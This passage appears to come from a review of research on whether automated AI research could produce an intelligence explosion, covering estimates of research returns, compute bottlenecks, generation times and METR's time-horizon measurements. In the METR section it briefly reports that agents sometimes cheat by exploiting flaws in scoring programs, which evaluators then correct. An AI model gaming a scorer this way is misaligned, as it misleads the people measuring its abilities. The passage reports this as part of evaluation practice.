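Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of software efficiency's growth by the logarithm of effort's growth gives an r of about 0.96.

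The evidence favors acceleration if papers are a good measure of effort, but if company budgets are a better measure, r is almost exactly at the threshold. Neither calculation covers the case where the stock of chips stops growing, which could push r well below 1.

### Why the true value could be higher or lower

The most serious bias comes from mistaking the effects of growing compute for software progress. Researchers had more compute every year in the period these estimates cover, and some improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. Counting all of those gains as software progress makes r too high for a period in which the stock of chips stays fixed, which is the period the hypothesis is about.

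Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by software quality, but quality above the level of compute has no effect. With compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms are less restrictive, but a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found progress of about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

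Davidson lowered his own estimate of r for this reason. He pointed to image recognition, where OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, while the research group Epoch AI estimated nine months. Researchers may have been making the easy improvements that each new generation of hardware allowed, and those would stop appearing if hardware were fixed.

The count of papers (or of authors, as Chan and colleagues describe it) could be wrong in either direction, because ideas move between fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a technique that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. If the neighboring fields grew more slowly than the one in the count, total effort grew more slowly than it seems and the true r is higher; if they grew faster, r is lower. Ho and Whitfill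 think the true r is probably higher than the estimate based on OpenAI's budget, because academic research has grown more slowly than the companies that draw on it.

Another problem is that the estimates measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently models run. Nobody knows whether research effort improves both at the same rate. It is also unclear how many extra researchers a gain in a model's ability should count as. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely stay on topic, would arguably make little difference to the world. Chan and colleagues add that mediocre researchers, however numerous, may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability matter more than the formula assumes, and the estimates of r are too low.

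Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for agents, and including them would raise r too. The effect may be large, since Eth and Davidson cite improvements of this kind that were each worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in particular domains. But nobody has shown that this omission cancels out the bias from growing compute, so it is a reason to widen the error bars more than to raise the central estimate.

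### Testing the loop before full automation

So far, r has applied to a company that has automated everything. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that can be tested earlier, while people still do part of the work. In their feedback loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. For each step, they ask how large a response a small increase produces. If the product of the three responses is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and compute don't grow.

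They have rough figures for two of the three. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that the same gain in algorithms would add as many. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

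Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the remaining response. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Over roughly that period, AI's effect on engineers' productivity rose from around zero to a fourfold gain, according to Anthropic's own engineers, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

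The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using that figure instead of threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below 9%. Other data could raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

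The 9% is also an average over a period in which the response was rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues take the same work as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. That seems reasonable, though the uncertainty in the threshold is as large as the distance to it.

### How long each round takes

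The formula treats progress as continuous, as if the whole automated workforce got every improvement the moment one researcher found it. In practice, a company has to test the improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of one loop the "generation time". It can be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a new main training run and decades for a new way of making chips.

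If a system starts at level 2 and gains the square of its current level in each three-month round, it rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after a year. If the same rule operates continuously, the level goes to infinity after half a round, or about six weeks, before the first successor exists.

Ord proves that this holds in general. If rounds never get shorter than some minimum, the curve cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain in each round. It can do so only if rounds shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each doubling halves the time for the next, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead shrink more slowly, taking one year, then a half, a third, a quarter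 and so on, the total time has no limit and the curve stays finite.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Very short loops, such as an agent rewriting its own tools, probably run out of improvements unless the underlying model changes too. Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortens each generation, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once generations cannot get any shorter, and finally level off as the software approaches its limits.

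The 17-month example runs into this problem from the third doubling on, when each doubling takes less time than a three-month training run. If the automated researchers received an upgraded model only once every three months, the same exponents would lead to a tenfold pace after about 27 months. That is a big difference for anyone trying to respond, but it is still very fast. Eth and Davidson also point out that more efficient training could shorten the runs. Ord suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, which seems sensible, since a company can record these much more easily than it can estimate r.

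Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a threshold like a nuclear reactor's. His "recursive reproduction number" is the gain that an improvement in AI brings to later research, multiplied by the share that survives review, testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if this number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1. For a fully automated company that loses none of the gain during review, testing and deployment, the number equals r.

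It is useful to account for the share of the potential gain that survives from the research to the finished system. With an r of 1.39, a company that lost more than about 28% of that gain would fall below the threshold for the feedback loop to speed up. Slow human review or a shortage of machines for experiments could cause a loss that large.

Burtsev also shows that speed alone is not enough to tell whether a company has crossed the threshold. In his basic version, more money and staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a company that has just crossed the threshold may look the same as one that is only spending more. Above the threshold, the delay limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. However much research a company does, the effect is multiplied by at most the reproduction number in each round. If that number is 1.5 and a round takes six months,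 the effect can grow by at most half every six months.

Amplification can also be temporary. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches broad human-level competence. AI still reaches that level in about 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. These figures are illustrative, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show different patterns and set the 24 years to match the median date of 2050 in a recent expert survey. The finding that a short period above 1 can leave a lasting lead doesn't depend on these figures.

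### Why the formula's infinity is not a prediction

If the 17-month example continues past the ninth doubling, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would be over after about 19 months. That result is absurd, and nobody in this debate expects it, so the formula must stop describing reality at some earlier point.

One reason is that economists have tested the formula on growth rates of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. With λ = 1.40, the formula implies that a thousand times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a researcher known for his work on OpenAI's early language models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. The copies would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries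 depend on earlier ones.

Another reason is that r must eventually fall below 1, since any program can do only so much with a given set of chips. The distance to that limit matters more than the infinity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after full automation. The 370-fold improvement needed for the tenfold pace is far below even the low end of that range. With exponents half as large, the improvement would have to exceed 100,000-fold, which would leave room for less than another tenfold improvement at the low end. But the range is an assumption about software that nobody has written yet, so we can't use it to determine how long an explosion would last.

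Some measures could go to infinity without anything strange happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's success rate reaches 100%. He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An agent with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

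Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. If a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it would be accelerating, but a curve that never reaches infinity would also fit those numbers. An r above 1 is evidence for continued acceleration over the measured range, and applying it beyond that range is extrapolation.

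### A burst with r below 1

If r is below 1, progress slows down after full automation, but it could still be extremely fast at first if millions of automated researchers replaced thousands of people.

Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that r is 0.7, and that automation makes progress ten times as fast at first. The first doubling of software quality then takes about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. The loop fades from there, with each doubling taking 23% longer than the one before, but the first six doublings still take only about five months, compared with 27 months at today's pace.

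The tenfold jump is an assumption, and a shortage of compute for experiments could make it much smaller. But the example shows why watching r alone is not enough. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case, in which automation makes progress ten times as fast but never accelerates it further. Every year would still bring a decade's worth of advances.

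## Checking what could hold the loop back

Even if a company's automated workforce doubled every few months, research might still have to wait for chips to run experiments, for people to do the work AI couldn't, or for a training run to finish. The formula for r omits these delays because labor is its only input. An r above 1 therefore shows that progress would accelerate if labor were all that research needed.

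### When labor cannot replace compute

Suppose an AI company suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers but no new chips. The extra researchers could get more out of every chip by planning each experiment more carefully and discarding weak ideas without testing them. Labor would then be a substitute for compute. But if nobody can tell whether an idea works without a large test, labor and compute would be complements, like pilots and planes, and most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

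Economists often express the difference with this formula:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labor, and Y is the research effort they produce together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labor. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily compute and labor can replace each other. At ρ = 1, a unit of labor always makes up for the same amount of compute. The lower ρ is, the more the scarcer input limits Y.

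Take a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, and start from K = L = 1, so that Y is also 1. The formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If labor grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the labor term shrinks to nothing and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Unlimited labor only doubles the research effort. Higher values of ρ give very different results:

| Research labor | Effort at ρ = −1 | Effort at ρ = 0 | Effort at ρ = 0.5 |
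|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

(At ρ = 0, the formula takes the form K^a × L^(1−a).)

Studies usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ) and is 0.5 in the worked case. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived how σ affects the feedback loop when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for explosive growth. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a human team of fixed size could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

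When σ is exactly 1, the loop accelerates only if r multiplied by labor's weight exceeds 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives labor a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, following a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With those weights, r would have to be above about 1.8. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, so most would no longer be high enough.

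### What companies did as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If labor and compute are substitutes, the companies should have bought so much more compute that salaries fell as a share of their research spending. That share should have risen if labor and compute are complements.

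When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in the ordinary way, as a number of operations, they estimated σ at 2.58. Compute per employee rose about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. By this estimate, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop the loop.

They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. If small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

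Data from the same companies gave opposite answers because their training runs grew so quickly. The companies shifted spending from staff to compute while a unit of compute got cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that compute can replace labor. But a near-frontier experiment got more expensive relative to wages, and by that measure the same shift suggests that companies could not do without the compute.

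Better algorithms would not relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments. If a new method makes all training twice as efficient, a small experiment achieves as much as one twice its size did before. But the frontier model benefits equally from the method, so the experiment is still just as far from the frontier.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research. They had a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they concede that the result based on those experiments "could be badly wrong."

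The more optimistic result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted how they calculated compute prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although it falls on the other side of their dividing line of 1. The difference may matter less than that suggests, because a σ just below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a great deal of it. With equal weights for labor and compute, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling on research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level, and a thousandfold increase in labor would raise effort about 16-fold.

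The most important question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and more research might improve the extrapolation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the frontier size can run a thousand times as many. If that factor stays fixed, it makes no difference to the loop, but automated researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating would keep loosening the constraint.

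Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, which could replace the assumed ratio for at least one company. Researchers would still need to run experiments at many different scales to find out how large a useful experiment has to be.

### Frontier models from modest training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to a Chinese news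 report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

If frontier runs no longer have to grow, neither do experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic version becomes the more plausible one. But "most" leaves open how much compute the very largest models used. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training all use so much of it. Small training runs therefore don't show that researchers could have found the better algorithms without a growing supply of chips. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the following year, but the software-driven hypothesis doesn't describe a company that can keep adding chips.

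Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that algorithms that help only in large training runs probably inflate estimates of r only a little. This is because he expects companies to compare each new model with a recent one that used only slightly less compute. In his hypothetical example, a company uses 10^25 operations in 2025 and three times as many in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient.

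That difference matters more than it seems to, because r depends on the growth rate, and going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold growth lowers that rate by about a quarter. The same correction would reduce an r of 1.39 to about 1.06. These numbers are invented, but companies could do the real calculation with models they already have, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

### Running short of data

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, developers have gotten around this by training models on the models' own successful attempts, and the same method would work in much of AI research.

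Better data selection can also stretch the existing supply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public data sets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Part of the gain from data came from broader collection, which may run out, but part came from better filtering and extraction, which agents could do. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the relative contributions of data and methods could be quite different at the frontier.

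### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9 but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never become more than ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described how much a computer program gains from running parts of its work in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human work with AI, where the part that limits the speedup is whatever is new enough to need a person's judgment.

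*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering inside AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the research labor, and labor is only one input to better algorithms. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data.

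A task can also resist automation when agents already seem to be doing it. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The essay compares the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the low branches. A person who picks the same number takes some from higher up, so the apples left on the tree are different. Models have improved since March and can now find harder improvements, but even a million copies of a model would not find the ones beyond its ability.

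Amdahl's law describes a fixed project with a fixed share of human work, but both can change. A company with almost unlimited cheap labor could choose projects that use more of it, such as by running thousands of analyses before asking a person for one decision. The human share can also shrink. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed rises from 10 times the original to 20 and then 40 times. If the share stops falling at 1%, the maximum stays at 100 times.

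Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this race between automation and the remaining bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model research as a network in which progress or automation in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Better software supplies more automated researchers to chip design, and better chips can run more of these researchers and more experiments. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth can become explosive if these loops are strong enough together, even though each field may face diminishing returns on its own. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

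This is a weaker claim than the software-driven hypothesis. It relies on hardware, and new chips and data centers take years to build, so the relief might come long after the shortage. The condition also concerns the speed of automation, which nobody can yet predict for the tasks that matter most. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress. The model shows that a few hard-to-automate tasks don't necessarily rule out an explosion, but not that companies will automate the rest fast enough.

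### Steps that have to wait for one another

Training is a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before. With more chips, a company can do more work at each step or carry out several runs at once, but it still has to make the adjustments within a run in order. Research is also sequential, on a larger scale, because the result of one experiment often determines which experiment is worth running next.

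Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual models miss this. They account for crowding through the exponent λ, but they still imply that a company could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a team trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

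He proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time without duplicating or obstructing one another's work. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Better parallelization technology lets a project use more researchers, but the number it can use at any given moment is still limited.

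The outcome depends on how fast the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises. If it keeps up with the workforce, the loop behaves as the usual models predict. If it rises somewhat more slowly, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. A rough estimate from the exponents behind the r of 1.39 is that the number would have to rise by more than 65% with each doubling of software quality for progress to keep accelerating.

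Nobody knows how well large teams of automated researchers would work together. They should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time jump for this reason. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation today, though developers may eventually be able to make automated teams more varied than human ones.

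Progress could also accelerate without a larger workforce. If each researcher becomes more capable and chooses better experiments, the same number of steps produces more progress. Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects to inferring its timing from past growth rates, because research teams have never grown fast enough to show where the ceiling is.

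He suggests an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Running the test again with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group can get before that happens. The result would apply most directly to small problems with a clear score, but no one has even that much evidence now.

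### Getting around the main training run

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around the long wait for a training run. A company can use more efficient methods to shorten the run, although it can't then use the same gain to make the model better. It can also keep training an existing model instead of waiting for a new one.

Kaplan's figures suggest that this later training can improve a model a lot. They compare each model's "loss" after its main training run, which measures how badly it predicts text, with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, which means its main training had gone less far, but it scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A company that watched only its main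 training runs would have missed these gains. Nobody knows how long they could continue without a better base model.

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it use more compute on each problem. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. He thinks this probably speeds up the most impressive advances, because a company can use the extra ability without training at that scale first. It could put an automated research team to work on harder problems in the same way, within days of a model's release. But running the team for longer would take chips away from experiments, so the company would save time by using more compute, which may already be its tightest constraint.

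## Measuring the length of task an AI can complete

Chip shortages would hold back automated researchers only once agents could do most of the research. The best-known measure of how close agents are to that point is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results, so the figure depends on the tasks METR chose and the people it timed, as well as on the agent.

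### Choosing the tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which they later revised and retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Of the 170 tasks they used, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning engineering. METR wrote the other 66, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds, for the study because the models of 2019 would have scored close to zero on a test with nothing shorter than a minute.

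The tasks range widely in difficulty:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers that represent its inputs | about 8 hours |

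Kwa and colleagues think the easiest meaningful step in a real software project takes about ten minutes. A task that takes about an hour could be a small job that someone would pay for on its own.

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. The instructions are often only a sentence or two, but they have to contain everything a competent outsider needs. METR keeps most tasks private so that developers do not train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

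Some scoring programs give partial credit, which METR converts to a pass or fail. In HCAST, the pass mark is the score the human testers were trying to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Many HCAST tasks are variations on one another, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can do one can usually do the others, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four crossword tasks, for example, counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

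In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Rein, a co-author of the paper, explained why nearly all the tasks involve computers. METR worries most about what AI could do in software, cybersecurity and AI research, and developers put much of their effort into the same fields. Programs that check code are also far easier to write than programs that judge short stories. Rein accepted the objection that such a test overstates what AI can do in fields that developers neglect. The objection is weaker when the question is whether AI can do AI research, although much of that work is also hard to score with a program.

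### Timing people

METR's human testers are mostly contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. METR uses only the successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes. Rein said that a failure by a qualified person is also evidence that a task is hard, but that METR would need many more attempts at each task to make good use of that evidence.

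METR combines the successful times by taking their geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking the root that matches the number of times. If three people need 1, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 27, or 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.3 hours. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take many times as long as everyone else, and one very slow attempt would dominate an ordinary average. METR had no suitable human times for 21 of the original tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

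The testers know their field but not the particular project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time. When METR had people fix a small set of problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's two-hour job in 7 to 24 minutes.

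Time is also an unusual measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that someone who knows calculus can solve certain differential equations in about the time it takes other people to multiply 67 by 34 by hand, even though the equations seem harder.

Rein replied that METR wants to leave out this kind of difficulty. Many benchmarks already test whether AI can answer questions that few people can, and models do very well on them. In 2025, models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and still fail at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Human working time roughly indicates how many steps a task takes, and Rein hopes it comes closer to measuring whether a system can carry a task through to the end, though he called this speculative. Some of METR's tasks fit the idea poorly. One requires finding two inputs that produce the same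 output from a modified version of an old cryptographic function, which depends more on knowing the right attack than on carrying out many steps.

### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent) and fix trivial problems. It then runs the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks. The agent now makes six independent attempts at each task, down from about eight in the 2025 paper. Every attempt has a limit on time and on the number of tokens the model can produce.

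Staff then look for attempts in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the scores. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to do the work. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR lacks the capacity to test every model. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. The top point on its chart is therefore the best model METR has measured, and a better one may already be in use.

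The earliest models had to be tested differently, because GPT-2, released in 2019, could do little more than continue a piece of text. Rein said that one reasonable way to ask such a model a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. This method works for a task like choosing a file name, but not for one that involves an hour of programming.

### From success rates to a time horizon

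For each task, METR now has a human time and a record of the agent's successes and failures. Agents tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, with a broad range in between where the results are mixed. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% in the shape of a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and e is about 2.718. METR finds the values of h and β (beta) that best fit each agent's results. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

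Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 4 hours, the odds are 1 to 1. Every halving of the task's length multiplies them by e^0.6, or about 1.82. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and it takes about 2.3 halvings to reach them, since ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31. Halving 4 hours 2.31 times gives about 48 minutes, which is the agent's 80% time horizon. The same curve gives these chances at other lengths:

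| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The curve declines gradually. This agent would complete almost a quarter of tasks four times as long as its time horizon and fail one in twelve tasks that take a person 15 minutes. A second agent with the same 4-hour time horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour and 48 minutes. The two agents would look identical on a chart of 50% time horizons, but most employers would prefer the second for routine work.

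Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% time horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. Both horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%. The choice of success rate therefore greatly affects the estimated length of task an agent can complete today, but barely affects how fast that estimate has grown.

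Many uses of AI need much higher reliability than 80%. On the curve in the example, the 99% time horizon would be a little over a minute. METR does not publish 99% figures, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If the scoring program wrongly failed one attempt in fifty, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

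The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount, whether from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dispute this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They find that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes.

### How people misread the figure

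According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* found that people often misinterpreted METR's chart because the measurements behind it are complex. The most common mistake is to think the time horizon is how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. They need to look up less, and they can often write a program in one go where a person would try things out. But an agent might also spend 30 hours on a task that a person could do in two, and the extra hours would not lengthen its time horizon.

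Another mistake is to add together the lengths of separate tasks. If an agent solves a thousand mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of the agent could each solve one problem without talking to the others. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts is also a short task by this standard. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

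The distinction matters for AI research, which includes a lot of both kinds of work. A company that wanted to test a thousand small changes to a model could divide the work among agents with short time horizons. But it would need agents with much longer horizons to pursue a single line of investigation for weeks, using each result to choose the next experiment.

A 50% chance is also an average over very different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the last group. Someone planning to give an agent a particular two-hour job therefore learns more from testing the agent on similar jobs than from its time horizon.

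Finally, an AI's time horizon depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons differed greatly, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent that can complete programming tasks that take people hours may be limited to tasks that take minutes in another field, so an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do everything a person does in a working day.

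### From two seconds to two hours

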